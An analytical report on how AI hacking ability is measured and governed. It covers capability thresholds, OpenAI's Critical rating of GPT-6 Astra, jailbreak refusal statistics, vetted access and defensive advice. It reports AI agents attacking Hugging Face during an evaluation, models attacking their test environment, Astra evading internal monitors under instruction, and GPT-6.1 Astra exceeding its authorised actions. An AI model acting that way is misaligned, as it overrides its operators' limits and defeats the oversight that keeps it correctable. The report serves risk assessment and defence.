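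Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 8% of attempts succeed, and each successful data theft costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is about $40 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the chance of gaining higher privileges from 70% to 85% and the chance of lateral movement from 65% to 80%. The overall success rate rises to about 12%, which alone would multiply the expected harm by about 1.5. If AI also doubles the number of groups and lets each make 75 attempts, the expected harm is about $179 million, roughly 4.5 times the original. A capability test might detect the improvement in skill but would miss most of the increase in harm.

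To connect these factors to test scores, Murray and colleagues ranked benchmark tasks by difficulty and asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor for attackers whose AI could solve tasks up to a given level. The experts gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. One expert gave the same estimates for every level of difficulty, and another gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI.

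Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, the one about a small company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight while playing five imaginary experts. It also assessed the small-company scenario, where its estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The estimated risk was higher with AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. The apparent falls in the other two are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers, because they came partly from Claude giving narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

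Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't adapt. The figures for "current" AI are also out of date, because they date from October 2025, when the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws.

The method makes disagreements easier to locate. Two experts who differ about the total harm can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of lateral movement. But errors in the test scores carry over into the estimates. Because the method rates an AI system by the hardest benchmark task it can solve, a token cap that stops the system from finishing harder tasks it could otherwise solve would lower every estimate based on that benchmark, and a memorised solution to a hard task could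 raise them all.

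## Capability thresholds and how they are applied

Developers decide whether to release a model by comparing test results with predefined capability thresholds, because estimates of expected harm are too uncertain to base the decision on. The highest cybersecurity thresholds mostly concern zero-days or attacks on well-protected systems. A model could therefore help criminals break into thousands of accounts with weak passwords and still fall below these thresholds.

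### Four ways to set a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an association of AI developers, compares four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold depends on the computing power used to train a model. This is easy to measure, but more computing power doesn't always make a model more dangerous. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm. These are what people ultimately care about, but nobody can yet estimate them reliably. An outcome threshold describes a particular scenario, such as the takeover of a company's network. A capability threshold describes what the model can do.

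Most developers use capability thresholds for cybersecurity because they are a better guide to risk than computing power and easier to apply than risk thresholds. The Forum also suggests combining methods. A developer could use computing power to pick out models that need a closer look, then compare each with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable.

### What the developers' thresholds cover

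The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds of four developers. The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta follow the wording the Forum collected in January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy the following month, so its entry may be out of date. The Google entry comes from the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which it revised in April. The Forum also covers Amazon and Microsoft, but not xAI.

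| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation |
| OpenAI | Critical | exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
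| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | take over a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
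| Meta | Cyber 3 | cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |

The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

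Google has only one cyber level. Before releasing a model that reaches it, Google must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must agree. Google doesn't require this step for internal use or further development, so its rule is closer to OpenAI's rule for High than to OpenAI's rule for Critical. In April, Google added lower "tracked" levels for some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for cyber.

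Google also recommends protecting the model's parameters against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but believes even tighter security would slow innovation too much, given that defenders can automate their work and society can adapt.

Google measures extra harm against a world without generative AI, but it can consider other companies' models when deciding whether to release its own. If an equally capable model is already public with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its release would add little risk. This is reasonable for one release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the company with the weakest safeguards would in effect set the standard for all of them. Google notes that some safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them.

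### From test scores to a decision

Somebody has to judge whether a model's test scores mean it has reached one of these thresholds, because none of the thresholds is itself a test score. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on a single evaluation. It recommends testing a model before and after adding safeguards, and again close to release, because late training can change what the model can do.

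The Forum suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning an attack, finding a zero-day and writing an exploit for it, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges or moving through a network, and attacking a hardened target without help. Only the fourth task depends directly on access to accounts, and the list doesn't include password guessing or reuse. The Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

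Much of the wording also concerns uplift, which is hard to infer from tests of a model working alone. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used capture-the-flag tasks to assess uplift and complete attacks to assess autonomy. AI agents did the capture-the-flag tasks, so the scores don't measure how much better a person would do with the AI's help. No adequate randomised trial has measured this for account takeover, and developers have to guess how large an improvement counts as "significant" or "meaningful".

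A model may cross a threshold between tests, so Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level. For example, the critical level might correspond to an 80% time horizon of 16 hours and the alert threshold to one of eight hours. AISI estimated in early 2026 that horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer that tests every six months could find one model just below the alert threshold and the next already past the critical level. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the safety margin too small.

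### How OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI began taking precautions well before it had firm evidence about Astra. In December 2025 it was already planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, and it immediately tightened security around the model.

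"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of proof than "meets". It is a sensible trigger for precautions, because a company that waited for proof would leave a dangerous model poorly protected in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's framework gives two conditions, and either is enough to meet the threshold. The first is that a model can, with no human intervention, find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits. The second is that it can devise and carry out complete, novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

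The main evidence came from two expert-led assessments. One produced the hardened-browser escape mentioned earlier, which began when the browser opened a file. In the other, Astra combined several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to move from an ordinary user account to root, the account with full control of the machine. This is also account compromise, but a stronger password would not prevent it. Astra had a working exploit within 12 hours, according to the security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI hasn't named the products because some systems may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't check how well protected they were.

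OpenAI concluded that these findings and the results of ExploitBench, the browser-flaw benchmark, and other tests "all together" put Astra at Critical. It didn't say which condition Astra met, but its summary closely follows the first. OpenAI seems to argue that Astra broke two important and well-protected systems, that its benchmark scores show a general skill rather than two lucky finds, and that it could therefore break many such systems.

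The weakest step is generalizing from two systems to many. ExploitBench adds little support for this step because it covers only one browser component. Irregular's tests support it better because Astra also exploited zero-days in a database system and on a phone.

OpenAI's summary is also slightly looser than the condition. It describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the phrase. A model that needed a person's help twice in a long attack would fit that description but fail the condition, which requires it to work without human intervention. The announcement doesn't specify how much the experts did during the two assessments.

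### "Many", "hardened" and "novel"

OpenAI's rating could still be right even though Astra did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, because a model can break into many hardened systems and still fail against others. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest tasks, but seven is a small sample. If those tasks were drawn at random from a larger set of similar ones, the result would be compatible with Astra being able to solve up to 41% of that set.

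OpenAI evidently doesn't require success on Irregular's hardest targets for a Critical rating. On 5 November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that this model also failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the 15 hardest tasks in a larger version of Irregular's benchmark.

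GPT-6 Cyber also shows that "many" is ambiguous. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. That is a lot of flaws, but they are all in one system.

AISI's Zero Energy result is relevant to the second condition because Astra had only an objective and no planted route to follow. OpenAI can't have relied on this result, which AISI published on 1 December, but it is the best public evidence that Astra can plan and carry out a whole attack. The router error and the missing protections make it debatable how far the network counts as hardened.

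| Word | Looser reading | Stricter reading | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | several different kinds of system | a large share of all critical systems | supports the looser reading only |
| Hardened | patched, with extra defences | every available defence in place | successes for OpenAI and AISI, but none on Irregular's fully hardened targets |
| Novel | a new combination of known methods | a method nobody has used before | Zero Energy fits the looser reading, and possibly the stricter one |

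Nobody has publicly shown that Astra is Critical on the strictest reading of all three words. It would still have been High, so OpenAI would have needed safeguards before release either way. Critical mainly differs from High in also requiring safeguards during development, and OpenAI had begun to strengthen those in August, when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating. The exact wording therefore affected Astra less than it might affect a model whose developer waits for proof before adding safeguards.

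The Frontier Model Forum found that several developers refer to "hardened" or "state of the art" defences but don't agree on what those are. A shared list of defences that a test target must have would make ratings easier to compare. The list would need frequent updates, since newer models might get past defences that stop current ones.

### Where password attacks fit

Trying common or leaked passwords is an old method that needs no zero-day and works best on badly protected accounts. Skill at it therefore doesn't count towards either condition for Critical, no matter how many accounts a model takes over.

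Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker uses a model against 100,000 small organisations and breaks into the 1,000 that have an exposed login page with a guessable password. Each break-in costs the victim $50,000, for a total of $50 million. Another attacker uses a more capable model against 20 well-protected companies and breaks into five, costing each $10 million. The total is the same, but only the second attack requires abilities that OpenAI would count towards its Critical threshold.

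The firewall campaign of early 2026 relied on weak passwords, which suggests that the first case is realistic. The attacker's failures against better-protected machines would count against a Critical rating for the AI, despite the campaign's scale.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered this objection directly, but its High threshold partly answers it. A model can reach High by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and those operations could include attacks on accounts. Software has long been able to try default passwords on exposed devices, so doing that faster removes no real bottleneck. A model that also sorted stolen files, worked out which accounts mattered and moved through each victim's network might well reach High, and OpenAI would then need safeguards before releasing it.

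*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique on the forum GreaterWrong, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold "extremely high". It objects that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates attacks. The objection is fair, although OpenAI's wording gives automation only as an example of removing a bottleneck. The critique expresses relatively little concern about misuse of models that stay on a developer's servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage group and banned its accounts, but only after several successful intrusions. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

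Another defence of the current thresholds is that developers wrote them for extreme harm. Multi-factor authentication is a cheap remedy for weak passwords, and the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people are more likely to use it. A zero-day in a common operating system threatens careful and careless organisations alike. Reserving the strictest rules for zero-days is therefore reasonable, provided that a lower level covers mass attacks on accounts.

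Other developers' thresholds are more likely to cover such attacks. Google's depends on expected harm, so a very large number of small thefts could count if the total harm were severe and the attacks qualified as high-impact. Meta's third threshold covers large-scale fraud, which often involves stolen accounts. Microsoft places help with simple phishing at Medium, the second-lowest of its four levels. The Forum regards it as an open question whether developers should add up the help a model gives to many unskilled attackers or consider only what it lets one attacker do.

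Models rated below Critical can also do harm that doesn't involve passwords. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a model without the Critical rating, since Astra, the first model OpenAI has designated Critical, was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version of the framework by early December. The changes it described mainly concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and would not by themselves change how the company rates a model that is good at attacking accounts.

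### Finding the costliest step

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a method that would give attacks on accounts more weight. They start with a set of typical attacks, drawn partly from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They break each attack into stages and consider how much time, effort and expertise each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They then design tests for the stages that hold attackers back and that AI might make much faster or easier.

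Suppose an intrusion takes a person 40 hours: two to get in with a leaked password, 30 to search files for better credentials and eight to reach the target. An AI that halves the time to get in saves one hour, while one that cuts the search to three hours saves 27. The search therefore deserves more careful testing, even if it looks dull. A benchmark of difficult exploits would not measure this saving.

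The 50 challenges include finding credentials on a network and using valid accounts. But the designers limited each challenge about exploiting flaws to a single service or machine, partly to stop the model from solving it with stolen credentials. This measures that one skill more cleanly, but an intruder who found a working password would have no reason to look for a flaw.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They propose combining the cost reductions into one score, possibly weighting each attack by how common or how serious it is. The choice of weights can change the result a great deal, as these invented figures show:

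| Attack | Fall in attacker's cost | Weight by frequency | Weight by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or reused passwords | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Phishing | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Zero-day | 10% | 5% | 70% |
| **Weighted average** | | **52.5%** | **21%** |

The same model lowers the average cost of an attack by about half or by about a fifth, depending on the weights. Attacks on accounts dominate the average under frequency weights but hardly affect it under severity weights, which produce a measure closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold. A developer could report both averages to show whether a model mainly makes common attacks cheaper or makes rare, serious ones feasible.

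Rodriguez and colleagues scored the challenges by success rate, which indicates only indirectly how much money or time an attacker would save. They concluded that the AI of early 2025 gave attackers more speed and scale rather than new abilities. Speed and scale may be most of the danger in attacks on accounts.

### Legal duties

Developers wrote these thresholds themselves and can change them, but some developers now also have legal duties to assess cyber risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, applies parts of the company's internal approach to its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It sets risk tiers for cyber offence, as well as for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

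The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories agree to assess cyber offence as one of four risks. The Code's definition of this risk focuses on large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and it covers models that make attacks much easier for unskilled people or increase the scale of attacks. A regulator therefore has more reason to ask about mass account theft under this definition than under OpenAI's definition of Critical, although a campaign that relied on default passwords might not count as sophisticated.

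The California law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. For cyberattacks, that is the risk of a single incident in which a model attacks without meaningful human oversight and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. In the invented example above, 1,000 break-ins cost $50 million in total, far below $1 billion. Even 30,000 such break-ins, costing $1.5 billion, might not qualify, because a court could treat each one as a separate incident.

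## How test results have affected model releases

None of these laws or codes requires a regulator to approve a model before release, so developers still decide what to do about a test result. In 2026, worrying results mostly changed who could use a model and what safeguards it had, though in one reported case they stopped a release. A decision that follows a test may have another cause, so the dates and the developer's stated reasons both matter.

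### Precautions in early 2026

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It applied the rating as a precaution because tests had not settled whether the model reached that level. OpenAI therefore strengthened the safeguards but still released the model. If the rating was too cautious, some customers had requests refused unnecessarily.

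Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted access to it. AISI later published its results, including the three complete runs of The Last Ones, so its report can't have caused the restriction. Anthropic may have acted on its own tests or on anything AISI told it privately. In the report, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, but it made no recommendation about releasing the model.

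Anthropic later split the line into Fable and Mythos versions, and in June it described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in a single system card, which sets out a model's test results and safeguards. AISI's range results are for Mythos models, so they don't automatically apply to Fable. They also don't explain the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted roughly 18 days.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

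On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from test results that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The next day it announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. These required isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's parameters. Automated monitors also had to watch every task in which Astra acted as an agent.

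Some delays that summer had causes other than test results. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to make its systems more secure. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI would presumably have needed that pause even if Astra had done badly on hacking tests. Because the security work overlapped with the response to the test results, it is hard to tell how much the test scores delayed Astra.

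OpenAI announced on 1 September that it had rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it published the system card, which gives more detail about the expert-led tests behind the rating. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. In the browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

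The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that other users could get help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but that the safeguards blocked requests to create exploits.

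OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without being asked. Its agents had previously attacked Hugging Face while working on an evaluation, and OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation. The test let models attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With cyber safeguards off for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

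That is a large improvement, but six days after the release OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. This weakens the case for the release, which depended partly on monitoring, although Astra evaded the monitors only under instruction.

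### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

A jailbreak is an instruction written to make a model give help it has been trained to refuse. In OpenAI's test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. The 95% intervals are 88.4–94.4% and 53.9–64.1%, so chance can't explain the gap. The test probably used about 350 prompts, judging by the width of the intervals, so about 30 would have got past Astra and more than 140 past Sol.

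The comparison favours Astra in two ways. OpenAI used AI models to write the prompts and told them to defeat its earlier models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts also came from attacker models that OpenAI had used to produce training data, so Astra may have learned to resist their style. The other half came from an attacker model not used in training. If Astra refused 98% of the first half and 85% of the second, it would average 91.5%, but an attacker with a new method would still succeed with 15% of prompts.

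The remaining 8.5% matters more if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.915ⁿ. The table also shows the effect of a second safeguard that stops 90% (an invented figure) of the requests that Astra failed to refuse.

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, refusals only | Astra, refusals only | Astra with a second safeguard |
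|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% | 4% |
| 10 | over 99% | 59% | 8% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99% | 35% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra's refusals, and between two and three to get past Sol's. Refusals alone would therefore slow a persistent attacker but not stop one.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, however. The 8.5% is the share of a fixed set of prompts that worked, and OpenAI didn't measure it by repeating each prompt until it succeeded. Perhaps the same 30 prompts would work every time and the other 320 never would. Repeating a failed prompt would then be useless, but anyone who learned a successful prompt would need only one attempt. People can also share a jailbreak that works, so later attackers may not have to find their own.

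A second OpenAI test comes closer to measuring persistence. The attackers converse with the model, study its answers and adjust their approach. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in a set number of attempts, so allowing more attempts makes the test harder. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were quite different from those used in its training.

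Both tests cover only the model's own refusals. The public version has further safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of misuse. Some scan the conversation, while others look for warning patterns in the model's internal calculations and can interrupt an answer while a second check runs. OpenAI can also restrict or ban an account that keeps making suspicious requests. An attacker who keeps retrying therefore risks losing access, which the table doesn't account for, though they may return with another account.

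When OpenAI tested the model and these safeguards together, previously reported cyber jailbreaks did not lead to working exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got the model to help with exploits, and added protections against them. One part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met the criteria for a serious one. To count, a jailbreak had to leave the model skilled enough to be useful, because some methods get an answer but make it worse.

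Many of OpenAI's own testers could see Astra's reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, which ordinary users can't, so their failure to find more jailbreaks is more reassuring. But attackers outnumber them and have no deadline, and OpenAI accepts that some jailbreaks that work on many requests probably exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

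### Vetted access for defenders

Many refused requests come from people who protect computers. A defender often needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which flaw to repair first. OpenAI's answer is Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak, which gives approved users a less restricted version of its models. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals verify their identity. OpenAI's figures for the share of tasks completed show how much difference Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders, makes:

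| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating an exploit to prove a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack with permission | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and repairing flaws. The safeguards therefore account for most of the difference between what Astra can do and what it does for an ordinary user. Approved users still face some limits. On a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with Daybreak Blue.

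Vetted access makes an approved user's account a valuable target. A criminal who took one over could ask for exploits that the standard version almost always refuses to create. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and individual users must switch on its stricter account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. An attacker could still get in with a stolen session token, and since vetting can only establish who applied for the account, somebody also has to notice when another person is using it.

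In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber to the programme. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a version trained to find flaws and confirm that they are exploitable while staying within a researcher's limits. OpenAI responded to the model's Critical rating by limiting access to users it selected instead of withholding the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

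This result concerns the model's propensity rather than its hacking ability, and OpenAI had already released a model rated Critical for hacking ability. Safeguards against misuse can block a criminal's request, but they are less suited to a model that goes too far while doing a legitimate job. For example, a customer might ask the model to check one server and find that it used a password stored there to log in to another. Monitoring might catch this, but possibly only after the login.

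The company evidently still sold a lighter model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) compares that model's price with its successor's.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in mid-November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, gives both models a Critical rating. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. These scores suggest that the ability is getting cheaper, since GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae describes GPT-6.2 Sol as the model for everyday work, so a Critical rating no longer applies only to OpenAI's most expensive models.

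OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber requests for both models. There are three possible causes:

- **Greater ability.** Infobae presents the tighter limits as a response to the models' results at finding and exploiting flaws.
- **Weaker resistance to jailbreaks.** In early tests, the models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. According to the card's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".
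- **AISI's test.** AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and it broke the defences of Zero Energy in every run.

The evidence is strongest for the second cause, because OpenAI itself linked the change to the jailbreak results. Regarding AISI's test, OpenAI said that it had applied stricter safeguards and extra checks on users at launch, after AISI had tested the earlier version. That order of events doesn't establish that AISI's result caused the change, because OpenAI could have made the same changes after its own tests.

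OpenAI acknowledges that the tighter limits obstruct some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Ordinary defenders therefore got less help from the newer model, even though it was better at hacking.

The models had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published its findings on 1 December. OpenAI responded that the public version already had stricter limits and required separate verification for its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

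### What government institutes can do

AISI often gets earlier and deeper access to models than the public does. It had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and it tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This requires the developer's cooperation, since ordinary customers can't switch the safeguards off. AISI has no legal power to block a release.

CAISI, the US counterpart, is part of NIST. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements covered testing and feedback, but the companies did not need the institute's approval to release a model.

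OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release a model. For GPT-6 Astra, they relied on a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and an internal report about the safeguards. OpenAI published a summary but kept some details private, partly because they could help attackers. Government tests can inform release decisions, but the developer chooses how much weight to give them.

Developers and testing institutes both publish results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. The card's outside tests of hacking ability came from Irregular. AISI reported the Zero Energy results on its own website. A separate report lets an institute choose its own emphasis and caveats, but this one came too late to help customers decide whether to start using the model.

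AISI's test also couldn't establish whether the launch version's stricter safeguards were strong enough, because it used an earlier version with the safeguards off.

### The argument over staged access

The main argument for staged access is that defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar help. A developer can also watch a small group of known users more closely than millions of strangers, correct mistakes before they spread and withdraw access from anyone who misuses the model. Mathur quotes AISI as counting safeguards and monitoring among the barriers that still separate success in a test from an effective attack.

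How much a head start helps depends on how quickly organisations use it. A model may find a flaw and write a fix in an afternoon, but someone still has to install it on every affected machine. If most customers take months to do that, attackers may get a comparable model first.

One objection to refusals is that they stop more defenders than attackers. This can happen even with an accurate filter, because most requests are legitimate. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 of a million security requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest, it stops 950 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. More than 95% of the requests it blocks are then legitimate. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

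Vetted access helps with this, but it helps some users more than others. A bank's security team can apply and wait, while the only administrator at a small charity may never hear of the programme, even though weak passwords and old software are probably more common at small charities. However, that administrator mostly needs help with updates, passkeys and checks for exposed login pages, which the standard version should allow. The restrictions probably do more harm to independent researchers, who look for new flaws and may have no large employer to vouch for them.

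Critics also object that developers judge themselves. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, designed the jailbreak test and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. It also stood to earn money from the release. Outside companies took part, but OpenAI's policies determined what counted as a harmful answer.

OpenAI's record only partly supports this objection. The company delayed Astra, reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and published unflattering results, including the drop in jailbreak resistance. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, praised it for reporting that drop plainly. But all these decisions were voluntary, and OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra after finding that it was more capable than its predecessor and, at first, easier to jailbreak. The adjusted refusals may have made up for this, but customers had to rely mainly on OpenAI's word. An independent test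 of the launch version, published before the release, would have given them better evidence.

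## Defensive decisions and open-weight models

Limits on who can use a model protect an organisation only until attackers get a comparable model without those limits. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, and advises organisations to leave any capable attacker fewer ways to get in. Passkeys protect logins best, but they don't stop an intruder who steals a session token or exploits a software flaw.

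### The NCSC's advice

Peter Haigh responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the day AISI published them. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. In an analysis that old, an organisation may have accepted the risk of a badly protected server because only a skilled and patient intruder could get from there to anything valuable. That reasoning is much weaker now that a model can get through a hardened network at a median cost of $168. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledged that his recommendations are not new but said they have become more urgent.

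His first priority is the systems an organisation exposes to the internet. It should disconnect those that don't need to be online, know who is responsible for the rest, and put them behind identity management or a corporate VPN, an encrypted connection that staff must log in to. In the firewall campaign of early 2026, the attacker guessed weak passwords on administration pages exposed to the internet, which would not have been possible if the attacker couldn't reach those pages. But a VPN has a login too, and firewalls like the ones in that campaign often provide the VPN. This supports the agency's advice, reported in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), to use passkeys or multi-factor authentication, particularly for remote access and privileged accounts.

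Haigh also wants organisations to patch exposed systems within hours rather than days. A published fix helps attackers locate the flaw, so organisations need to install it before attackers can build an exploit. If a company installs fixes after 14 days and attackers need ten days to build an exploit, the company is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days. These figures are invented, but in OpenAI's test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in more than half of its attempts. Fast patching leaves little time to check whether a fix breaks something, and it doesn't protect against zero-days.

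Some old systems can't be scanned, patched or monitored. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC wants organisations to replace these or take them offline if they face the internet, and to assume until then that an intruder may already have got in. ARTEMIS's break-in to an old server on the university network illustrates the risk.

The evidence on continuous monitoring is more mixed. Zero Energy had no security staff, so it couldn't measure how much they would have helped. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which models attacked a copy of the institute's research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. Buying an alerting product is evidently not enough, and someone still has to act on the alerts. In the year to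 August 2026, the NCSC's warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises, according to ITPro.

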